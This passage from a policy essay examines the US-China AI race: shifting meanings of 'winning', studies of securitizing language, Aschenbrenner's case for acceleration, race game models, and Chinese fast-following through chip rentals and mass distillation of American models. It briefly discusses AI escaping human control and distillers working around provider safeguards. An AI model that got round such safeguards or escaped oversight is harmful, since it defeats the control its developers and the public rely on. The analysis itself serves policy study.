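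The new administration kept the word "race" but often changed what it meant by winning. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks said winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". On this view, the danger is that Chinese products become the global standard, and the United States should respond by exporting its chips, software and standards as widely as possible.

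In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. According to Transformer, the plan's first line puts the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI", and the plan pursues that dominance mainly through wide adoption of American technology. It also called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of AI infrastructure, pressure against state AI laws and more government purchasing. The race kept a military meaning, since most of the emphasis on purchasing fell on the Defense Department. But officials were now using the language of national survival to describe something closer to a competition for market share, even though losing customers abroad does not normally threaten a nation's existence.

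The change is clearest in export policy. Someone who fears that China will reach AGI first wants to deny it chips. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. Both he and the officials behind the 2022 controls said they were trying to beat China.

### Measuring the language

The history above draws on well-known texts, and a different selection might lead to a different account. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, whose scheme of threat, risk and normal politics came up earlier, tried to be more systematic. They collected 25 speech acts from American government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*, and labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "militarization", "regulation" and "adversary". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added more after a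 first round of reading. Software counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" came up 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457 and "threat" 383.

Their clearest result comes from comparing an NSCAI report with Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The figures are shares of all the codes in each document.

| Code | NSCAI report | Biden's 2023 order |
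|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that military language was almost seven times as dense in the NSCAI report as in the order, while regulatory language was about six times as dense in the order as in the report. They counted 696 references to China in the report. "Adversary" made up 5.5 percent of the report's codes, and "risk" made up 42 percent of the order's.

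Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the way officials talk about AI depends on where they work. Security and defense bodies tended to describe threats from a named opponent, while civilian departments described risks to manage. Two of the 25 texts used no security language at all, including a 2024 State Department statement about AI and sustainable development. Scientists mostly spoke on behalf of humanity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, for example, called for international management of catastrophic risks. Aschenbrenner was an exception, casting the United States as the defender of the free world against China. Most of the threat-centered documents came from Trump's first term, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells wondered whether the party in power also mattered, but they had too few texts to say.

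Their date for the NSCAI report is probably wrong. They cite the interim report of November 2019 but count 696 references to China. The interim report has 96 pages, so it would need an average of more than seven mentions per page, including the bibliography. Its first tenth contains six, and later pages discuss China more directly, but hardly enough to make up the difference. The count would be plausible for the final report, which VentureBeat says is 756 pages long. If they did code the final report, their figures describe a document from 2021, after Biden took office, which further weakens the hint that threat language belonged to Trump's first term.

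Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose government documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the study doesn't measure how common security language is in government statements about AI overall. Some of the contrast between the two main documents comes from their purpose. An executive order tells agencies what rules to write, and Congress had told NSCAI to study defense. The codes also don't distinguish description from advocacy. "Militarization" made up 43.7 percent of the codes in a Congressional Research Service report, far more than in NSCAI's, but the research service exists to brief lawmakers, and a neutral account of how armies use AI would get the same label as an argument for expanding that use. The article gives no evidence on whether a second coder would have labeled the passages the same way.

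Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also did not test whether any audience accepted these claims, and a government can issue a mild text while acting severely. The Biden administration had imposed the chip controls only a year before it issued the order that scored so low on militarization.

In 2018 Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding reported that a Google search for "AI arms race" returned more than 50,000 results, against fewer than 300 before 2016. The growth is too large to be an accident, but the count includes people who used the phrase to object to it. Kerry McInerney cites these numbers in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a 2024 article in the journal *Big Data & Society*. She followed the news through daily alerts in 2022 and 2023 and read the American coverage closely. In her view, it presents the race as a clash between two civilizations that cannot cooperate, and revives the fears of Japanese industry common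 in the 1980s. She warns that such coverage can cast Asian Americans as agents of a foreign power, and points to the Justice Department's China Initiative of 2018 to 2022, which looked for Chinese spies in American research institutions. Her method shows that these themes exist, but not how much of the coverage contains them or whether the coverage changed what officials did.

McInerney also discusses a historical comparison by Belfield and Ruhl that is relevant to Kuiken's advice to assume that China may be ahead. The United States built up its nuclear arsenal partly because it falsely believed that first the Nazis and then the Soviets had overtaken it. The comparison shows that assuming the worst about a rival has its own downsides, even when nobody is acting in bad faith, though it doesn't prove that China is behind in AI.

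### When winning makes acceleration urgent

Before 2026, the main efforts to describe AI progress as a contest with China did not rely on evidence that AI was accelerating its own development, and little such evidence existed. When it arrived, its importance depended on what people meant by winning the contest.

| Meaning of winning | A prominent version | Policy on chips | What faster AI research changes |
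|---|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | Schmidt and Work, 2021 | Tighten controls on chip-making equipment | Better tools sooner, if the armed forces can adopt them |
| First to superintelligence | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024 | Deny China the most advanced chips | The end of the race comes nearer, and each month of lead may be worth more |
| Market share | David Sacks, 2025 | Sell, so that China has less reason to make its own | Better products sooner, though price and availability also decide sales |

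Schmidt and Work's main complaint about the military was that it was slow to use AI that already existed. If they were right, doubling the speed of an AI lab's research does little for a Pentagon still learning to use last year's models. A company competing for customers gains more from faster research, but it can also lose to a slightly worse product that is cheaper or more open. A three-month pause for safety tests might cost it sales, many of which it could win back later.

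People who want to reach superintelligence first cannot be so relaxed, because for them the same three months may decide the outcome. METR's estimate of a doubled pace therefore sounds like an emergency to them, but like good business news to people focused on exports.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would object that the distinction is temporary, since the first country with superintelligence would also have the best weapons and the best products. That objection is fair, but it depends on the explosion happening, so officials who doubt that AGI is near have no reason to accept it.

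Strong evidence of acceleration makes the market-share view harder to defend. If Sacks and Krishnan take that evidence seriously, selling advanced chips to China starts to look reckless, because the chips could help a rival automate its own research. If they dismiss it, they lose the best argument that a few months of delay endangers the nation, and must defend speed on the ordinary grounds of growth and trade.

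## The argument from self-accelerating AI to going faster

People who now cite measurements like METR's to argue for speed mostly repeat the argument in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The strongest form of that argument is as follows.

1. AI has begun to speed up its own development.
2. As progress gets faster, a lead of a few months grows into a decisive strategic advantage.
3. China is racing to superintelligence, or soon will be.
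4. If the United States slows down, it gives up its lead.
5. A country that is well ahead can spend part of its lead on safety, while a country with a rival close behind cannot.
6. Therefore the United States should go faster.

The step about safety gives people who worry about losing control of AI a reason to support the race. Without it, the argument would persuade only those who fear China more than they fear AI. Aschenbrenner himself worried about losing control. Kannegieter (2024), who thought the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI was imminent needed more scrutiny, notes that he had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. In his chapter summaries, which BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness* reproduces, Aschenbrenner calls that problem unsolved and says that failure "could easily be catastrophic". His answer, in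 a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, was that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" parts of it to do extra safety work at the critical moment.

Fortune (2025), which spoke to more than a dozen people who know him or his industry, reports that he turned ideas already circulating in the labs into a convincing story. He now runs a hedge fund that bets on that story coming true.

Officials tend to use a shorter version of this argument. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the Manhattan Project-like program to his fellow commissioners, skipped the step about safety when he defended it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a policy report, is closer to Aschenbrenner's version. It treats China as a genuine competitor because of its engineers, energy supply and access to chips, and acknowledges in a footnote that superintelligence may be impossible to control.

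### From automated researchers to a decade of progress in a year

Aschenbrenner made his case for an intelligence explosion in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the essay's second chapter. He expected AI companies to have enough chips by about 2027 to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, who would soon work at ten or more times human speed. A leading laboratory at the time had a few hundred researchers. He argued that the added researchers would make progress ten times faster, rather than a million times, and squeeze a decade of improvements in algorithms into a year.

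He thought the most serious obstacle was compute, since 100 million researchers sharing the same chips might spend their days waiting for experiments. He replied that they would waste far less compute. They could test ideas on small models, check every line of code before starting a run, and predict many results without running anything. Colleagues told him that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments could by itself save three to ten times the compute on most projects.

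He also conceded that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, and that humans would slow the whole process until AI could do it. He expected this to cause a delay of a couple of years, with the tenfold speed-up arriving by 2028. He accepted that ideas get harder to find but thought a millionfold increase in research effort would more than make up for this. The objection he found most compelling came from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories if extra research effort is so valuable. One possible explanation is that academics have few chips. If so, research effort achieves little without compute, and compute may limit progress more than Aschenbrenner supposed.

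The evidence from 2026 fits Aschenbrenner's forecast so far, but it does not confirm the most important part, the jump from a twofold to a tenfold speed-up. By his own reasoning, partial automation should produce a modest speed-up, such as the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic. Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts for specific dates, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

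### How much a six-month lead is worth

If two countries improve at the same rate, one six months behind the other, and some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, the leader's score is 2^(6/d) times the follower's. The table shows this ratio for doubling times of seven and four months, the old and new figures for METR's time horizon, and for three months, in case the doubling time keeps shrinking.

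| Capability doubles every | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |

Acceleration therefore makes a six-month lead worth more. But each row assumes a constant doubling time, which keeps the leader's relative advantage constant. If the doubling time is four months, a follower who stays six months behind trails by a factor of 2.8 every year.

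A lead widens without limit only if the doubling time keeps shrinking. In the earlier made-up example, a laboratory cuts the time to each new generation of models by a third, starting from twelve months. If a rival follows the same schedule six months late, then after two years the leader has finished two generations and the rival one. After 35 months, the leader has finished eight and the rival four, although the rival is still six months behind. This is the strongest version of the claim that a small lead becomes decisive, and it depends on a real intelligence explosion.

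Aschenbrenner's own figures give a sense of how far current evidence is from that. He put the normal improvement in algorithms at about threefold a year, so a country with a six-month lead would be 1.8 times ahead. At twice that pace it would be 3.2 times ahead, and if a decade of progress happened in one year, it would be more than 300 times ahead. METR measured benchmark scores, not the efficiency of algorithms, so the comparison is loose, but a country 3 times ahead is in a very different position from one 300 times ahead.

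A large lead on a benchmark doesn't imply an equally large lead in power. If one model can complete tasks that take a person sixteen hours and another can manage only four-hour tasks, that doesn't make the first four times as good at designing missiles or give its owner four times as many. Military strength requires factories, trained troops and large numbers of working weapons, none of which the benchmark measures.

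The ratio could also understate the leader's power. A model just good enough to find every submarine in an enemy's fleet would be far more useful than a slightly worse one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if capability jumped very quickly and the leader could disable a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Aschenbrenner expected such a jump and compared it to the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, which multiplied explosive yields a thousandfold in seven years.

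Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find such a jump far from obvious. They suggest that if AI systems were numbered by level, level 30 might dominate level 15 but not level 29. They also point out that a follower can steal a leader's model. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a common five-point scale, where five would keep out a determined and well-funded state.

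Aschenbrenner agreed about theft, predicting that the United States would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). This weakens the case for going faster, because if China can copy whatever American laboratories build, faster research moves both countries forward and leaves the gap unchanged. Aschenbrenner's solution was an immense security effort, so his argument supports speed only once the laboratories can keep their secrets.

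### Does a lead buy safety?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a technology race that can test this claim. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

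A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on what the paper calls enmity. At enmity 0, a team is just as happy if its rival wins, and at enmity 1, it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The three researchers then calculate the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, each knows the other's capability, enmity is 1, and µ is 2. If the leader took full precautions, its score would be 0.5, and the follower could win by cutting some of its own. So the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3, which gives it a score of 1.2, the most the follower could reach by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. With a lead of 0.8, the leader could have kept a safety level of 0.8, and the risk would have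 been 20 percent. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

So racers are right, within this model, that a bigger lead allows more safety, but enmity matters just as much. With a lead of 0.5, a team takes full precautions if enmity is 0.5 and only half of them if enmity is 1. Aschenbrenner feared that a Chinese victory could bring a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world, according to a *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anyone who considers that as bad as losing control of AI has an enmity of 1. Successfully presenting China as a threat to survival therefore reduces the safety that a given lead allows, because the follower becomes willing to take greater risks to win and the leader has to respond.

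The model doesn't cover the racers' proposal to invest more and widen the lead, because teams in it can't choose their capability. If only the leader invests more, the lead grows and safety improves, but if both sides do, the gap may stay the same.

The paper's most surprising finding is about information. The table shows the average risk of disaster for two teams when µ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

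| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% |

Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' have no reason to think they are behind, and at these settings a small cut in precautions raises their chance of winning too little to be worth the added danger. Once each team knows its own capability, weak teams take risks to make up for their weakness. When teams also know each other's capability, even a strong team cuts precautions if its rival is close in capability.

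Evidence of acceleration is partly information of this kind. When METR publishes an estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving, other laboratories learn something about how they compare, and those that find they are close behind have a new reason to hurry. Anthropic's redactions hid its methods from competitors but not its pace, and in the model, knowing the pace is enough to raise the risk.

That is a weak reason to keep acceleration secret. The model includes only competitors, not the legislators, inspectors and voters who can't restrain a race they don't know about. It also leaves out information about danger, which might persuade a team to take more precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors found cases where secrecy increases the risk. With two teams, low enmity and a small µ (0.5 for both), the risk is 67 percent if everyone's capability is public and 78 percent if each team knows only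 its own.

When µ is small, cutting precautions gains a team a lot compared with the natural differences in capability between teams. Acceleration may lower µ, because faster progress makes each skipped month of testing worth more, unless the differences in capability grow just as fast. If µ fell from 2 to 1 in the example with public information and an enmity of 1, the risk would rise from 42 to 67 percent.

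### Why critics think the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of those who want to race and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence would let one country dominate all others, then China has a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or strikes on data centers. They see three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not realize what superintelligence means, but then it would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but they doubt that anyone could hide a project of that size. Or China might believe it could win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to have a lead it could use to work on safety.

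Rendall and colleagues are less sure that war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over computers that have done no harm yet. But the researchers think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also note that AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, so two countries could each believe they would win a war. The evidence of acceleration that persuades Washington to hurry could also persuade Beijing that time is running out, a danger the racers rarely discuss.

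Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI could give a country a decisive advantage, a loss of control would also be worse and more likely. An AI strong enough to defeat every army would be strong enough to defeat the country that built it. And a lead becomes decisive only if capability rises extremely fast, which leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of tests that show when a system is too dangerous to develop further, which are of little use to a company or country that will not stop.

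Some dangers would remain even if the United States won the race and kept its AI under control. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Rendall and colleagues similarly respond to Aschenbrenner's fear of totalitarian rule by arguing that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

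Critics also disagree with racers about what kind of game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. In their example, each country gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Inspections wouldn't have to be perfect to give it that much confidence.

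Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1, because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner may not dominate anyone. This makes racing alone no better than mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

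Their revised numbers favor racing more than this suggests. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint both have a payoff of 3, and if the rival races, racing has a payoff of 1 and restraint 0. Racing never does worse, so it is the better bet if there is any chance that the rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need the further claim that one country's choice changes the other's. Suppose China would race with 90 percent probability if the United States did. Racing would then be worth 1.2 to the United States on average, and restraint would be worth more only if it brought that probability below 60 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against giving much weight to the exact payoffs, so the 60 percent is only an illustration. The disagreement is about how strongly China would respond to American restraint.

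### What racers can answer, and what their case depends on

One of the best replies available to supporters of racing appears in *The Manhattan Trap* itself. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead, since 10 percent is less than 20. For humanity as a whole, though, if China were also 10 percent likely to lose control, American restraint would reduce the chance of a global loss of control from 10 percent to 2. Katzke and Futerman would add that an agreement could reduce the 20 percent chance that China builds superintelligence.

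But an agreement needs verification, and advocates of racing can argue that self-accelerating AI would make this harder. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could detect a superintelligence project because it would need enormous data centers, but they admit that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, might change this. Automated researchers would be working on better algorithms, so the faster AI improves itself, the sooner a treaty based on counting data centers could become useless. Critics can reply that this makes an early agreement more urgent, but advocates of racing can reasonably ask how long it would hold.

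Racers can also answer the claim that China must either be unaware of superintelligence or be willing to fight over it. A Chinese company could automate AI research just to win customers, without anyone in Beijing planning to dominate the world. China could then reach an intelligence explosion without seeing the American project as a reason for war.

Finally, racers can argue that safety research needs advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge two versions of this argument: researchers learn most from the systems they are trying to make safe, and capable AI could do some of the research itself. On this view, a country that slows down also gives up some safety progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that many protections are social. Faster AI doesn't speed up legislative deliberation or agreements between governments to nearly the same degree.

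The claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development has the best evidence of any in the argument, but it gives little support for racing by itself. Under mild acceleration, each month of delay sets a country back further, but not irrecoverably. The case for racing depends on the much stronger claim that a lead of months will become decisive, which requires a self-sustaining intelligence explosion, secrets that don't leak, and weapons that can overcome nuclear deterrence.

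The case for racing also depends on China racing whatever the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and they dispute that the two countries are in a race to AGI. The claim that slowing down gives up the lead has some basis, since a pause does lose progress, but if Parrack is right about the American advantage in compute, the United States could make up some of the loss.

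The step about safety requires a government or company that will actually use its lead to slow down for safety work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, given how little interest it has shown in whether superintelligence does what people intend. Aschenbrenner planned to use some of the lead this way during the intelligence explosion, when the extra safety work would matter most. Someone who takes METR's estimate as a sign that the explosion has begun, and accepts the rest of his argument, should therefore want the United States to start slowing down soon, though the same estimate will make every month of the lead look too valuable to give up.

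## Whether China is racing, and what a slower American pace would cost

The argument for racing depends on two testable claims about China. The first is that China is trying to build superintelligence, or soon will be. The second is that the United States would lose its lead by slowing down. The second could be true even if the first is false, because Chinese companies competing for customers might overtake a slower United States.

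### What the Chinese government plans to do with AI

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government, and are not aiming for AGI. Their main program for this is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025. According to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, which retells an article from *Foreign Policy*, the targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though it is unclear what the percentages measure. An official who has to meet such targets gains more from putting AI into factories and hospitals than from helping a laboratory build the world's most capable model.

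These plans matter more than their American equivalents would. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) describes Chinese AI innovation as driven by state planning and American innovation as driven by private investment. China's legislature passed the latest plan, the 15th Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. In it, Beijing promises to "explore development paths" for general AI. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but takes "explore" as a sign that Beijing is not convinced that today's methods are the only route to AGI. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found that many of the passages on development repeat the AI+ Initiative almost word for word. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With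 AI* (2026), a commentary, calls the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 smartest language models.

*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the plan gives the subject less than half a sentence in 140 pages. Even that reference may not mean AGI in the American sense. A commenter argues that the Chinese phrase is better translated as "general-purpose AI" and has appeared in Chinese plans since 2017. The reply is that a five-year plan carries more weight than the earlier documents because its goals usually affect officials' promotions.

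Beijing's chip policy is better evidence than the wording of its plans, because a wrong decision about chips could do serious damage. In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top AI chips. According to 80,000 Hours, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected superintelligence to be decisive within two years would want every advanced chip it could get. There is also no public sign that Beijing has gathered the country's chips into one project, as a Chinese Manhattan Project would require. Companies such as ByteDance and Tencent get their own chips, and Avi Parrack, whose case for pacing came up earlier, treats the pooling of Chinese compute as something that might happen.

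A government that expected a long contest and wanted its own chip supply might also refuse the chips. Beijing's decision is therefore stronger evidence against a sprint to superintelligence than against ambition in general.

### Signs of Chinese ambition

Some founders of Chinese AI companies want to reach the frontier and pass it. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, citing a source familiar with the company, reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, came to see language models and AGI as a good bet because of ChatGPT. In July 2024 Liang said that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to originality. In June 2026 Jie Tang, a cofounder of Z.ai, predicted that before the end of the year China would match Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed the White House.

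The Chinese government's interest in AI has grown too. The Five-Year Plan commits the state to "extraordinary measures" in support of AI, quantum technology and other fields, and MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed a new confidence in the plan. In July, Xi Jinping gave what *Kimi and Xi*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, calls his biggest speech on AI yet. In a 2025 assessment quoted by Just Security, American intelligence agencies concluded that China almost certainly has a national strategy to "displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030".

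That assessment is the strongest official support for the view that China is racing, but it concerns influence, which a country can gain by selling cheap and open models, and does not mention superintelligence. The founders' statements show that some Chinese companies are aiming at AGI, as American companies are, but not that the state is funding or directing the effort. A secret program would leave few public traces, so the lack of evidence for one counts for less than usual. Still, the public evidence fits a government that wants to lead an industry much better than one that is racing to superintelligence.

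This could change quickly if a Chinese model shocked Beijing the way Mythos shocked Washington. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Xi would then license such models, lock them down or "let it rip". Only the last choice would fit the picture of China as an unrestrained rival that American advocates of speed have in mind.

### How Beijing securitizes AI, and how each side's fears could feed the other's

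The Chinese government also makes security arguments about AI. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) studied official statements and found that the central government was securitizing AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. He traced this to old anxieties about technological backwardness, the party's concern for the security of its rule, and rivalry among the great powers.

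Beijing therefore has to persuade different people than Washington does. An American president who wants a new program may need votes from Congress. Beijing can usually authorize its own measures, but it needs provinces to spend money, companies to change suppliers and scientists to research the subjects it favors. If Zeng is right, some of the alarming Chinese language that Americans quote as proof of hostile intentions was written to get Chinese officials and firms to cooperate. Zeng wrote before ChatGPT, so his finding concerns AI in general and doesn't show that Beijing now fears an American superintelligence.

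Zeng also warned that securitization could harm China's own aims by making its AI policy inward-looking and nationalistic. The H200 decision fits his warning because it left Chinese companies short of good chips for the sake of self-reliance.

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could by itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could raise the risk of conflict. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that the story of a race between the United States and China could become self-fulfilling.

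American claims that China is racing could push it to race. American officials make this claim and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese officials see an attempt to hold their country back and decide that AI is more strategically important than they had thought. They announce extraordinary measures, which American officials cite as proof that China was racing all along. Parts of this have happened, but China wanted technological independence long before the 2022 chip controls, so it is hard to say how much the American claims contributed.

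An American slowdown would not automatically break the cycle. In September 2026, Chinese experts said that the American camps for and against slowing AI both aim to contain China, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was apparently relaying China's *Global Times*, so the article shows what state media tell their readers rather than what Chinese leaders believe. But many American proposals for pacing come with tighter chip controls, which gives the experts' claim some basis.

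ÓhÉigeartaigh's warning is a good reason to be careful about claiming that China is racing, but it is less useful to an official who has to decide what to do if the claim has since come true.

### How Chinese laboratories stay close

Whether or not Beijing is racing, Chinese laboratories have kept within months of American ones with far fewer chips. They have done so in large part by fast-following, which means using a leader's work to advance with fewer resources than the leader needed.

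The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer prompts one model many times and trains another on the answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It becomes contentious when a company does it to a competitor without permission. Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million such exchanges. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese companies.

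Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains why distillation works so well. American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly until it finds what works. A company that distills gets the solutions without running the failed attempts itself. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Because DeepSeek was copying its own model, the experiment shows that the method works but not how much China has gained from Claude.

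Laboratories that trail by a few months have other advantages. They can read about techniques that others have shown to work, and they can buy specialized training data months later for a fraction of the price. Researchers can take ideas to new jobs, and spies can steal models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a shortcut helps a laboratory with little compute catch up only if it helps that laboratory more than its richer rivals. Distillation meets this condition, since laboratories at the frontier have no better model to copy. A more efficient algorithm often does not, because American companies can adopt DeepSeek's published methods too.

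80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese companies legally bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, and one smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. Renting chips abroad matters most, because American rules did not stop a Chinese company from using Nvidia's best chips in a foreign data center. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing with suitcases full of hard drives holding their training data to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers.

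### Measuring the lead

Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This is what the blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls a backward-looking gap. It measures how long ago American models performed as well as Chinese models do now. A forward-looking gap is the time China would need to reach today's American frontier, which is harder to estimate because it depends on China's future compute, talent and tools.

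Neither figure measures what matters for pacing, which is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) take up that question in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, made with China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States.

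The most careful attempt to separate the two is a ChinaTalk article based on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast-following.

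A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. Recovering 6.5 months through distillation is therefore like having four times as many chips, as 80,000 Hours describes it.

ChinaTalk thinks the true lead is larger still, by perhaps two months, because Epoch AI dates models by their public release and American companies often use their best models internally for months beforehand. It also suspects that fast-following is worth more than IFP's figure, which covers only distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* also says the lead might be far larger than seven months. The institute uses this to argue for a crackdown on China, while supporters of pacing use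 it to argue that America has room to slow down.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both rely on IFP, and much of the evidence on the scale of distillation comes from Anthropic. Anthropic attributes the small gap to Chinese talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation, but it sells the models that Chinese companies copy and wants Congress to act against those companies.

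Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says that this and other safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If IFP is right and the safeguards hold, the gap should grow toward 13 months. Late in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the gap could reach nine months. The American government tightened its rules on rented chips at about the same time, so it would be unclear which change had caused a wider gap.

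### Nine times or sixteen times

ChinaTalk puts the American compute advantage at about sixteen to one, and Parrack puts it at nine to one. ChinaTalk compares what leading American laboratories can use with what Chinese laboratories can use, including compute they rent abroad, whereas Parrack compares the two countries, which lets him ask how many AI workers each could field across its economy and armed forces. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), by Lennart Heim, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also compare countries, and both put the advantage at about ten to one.

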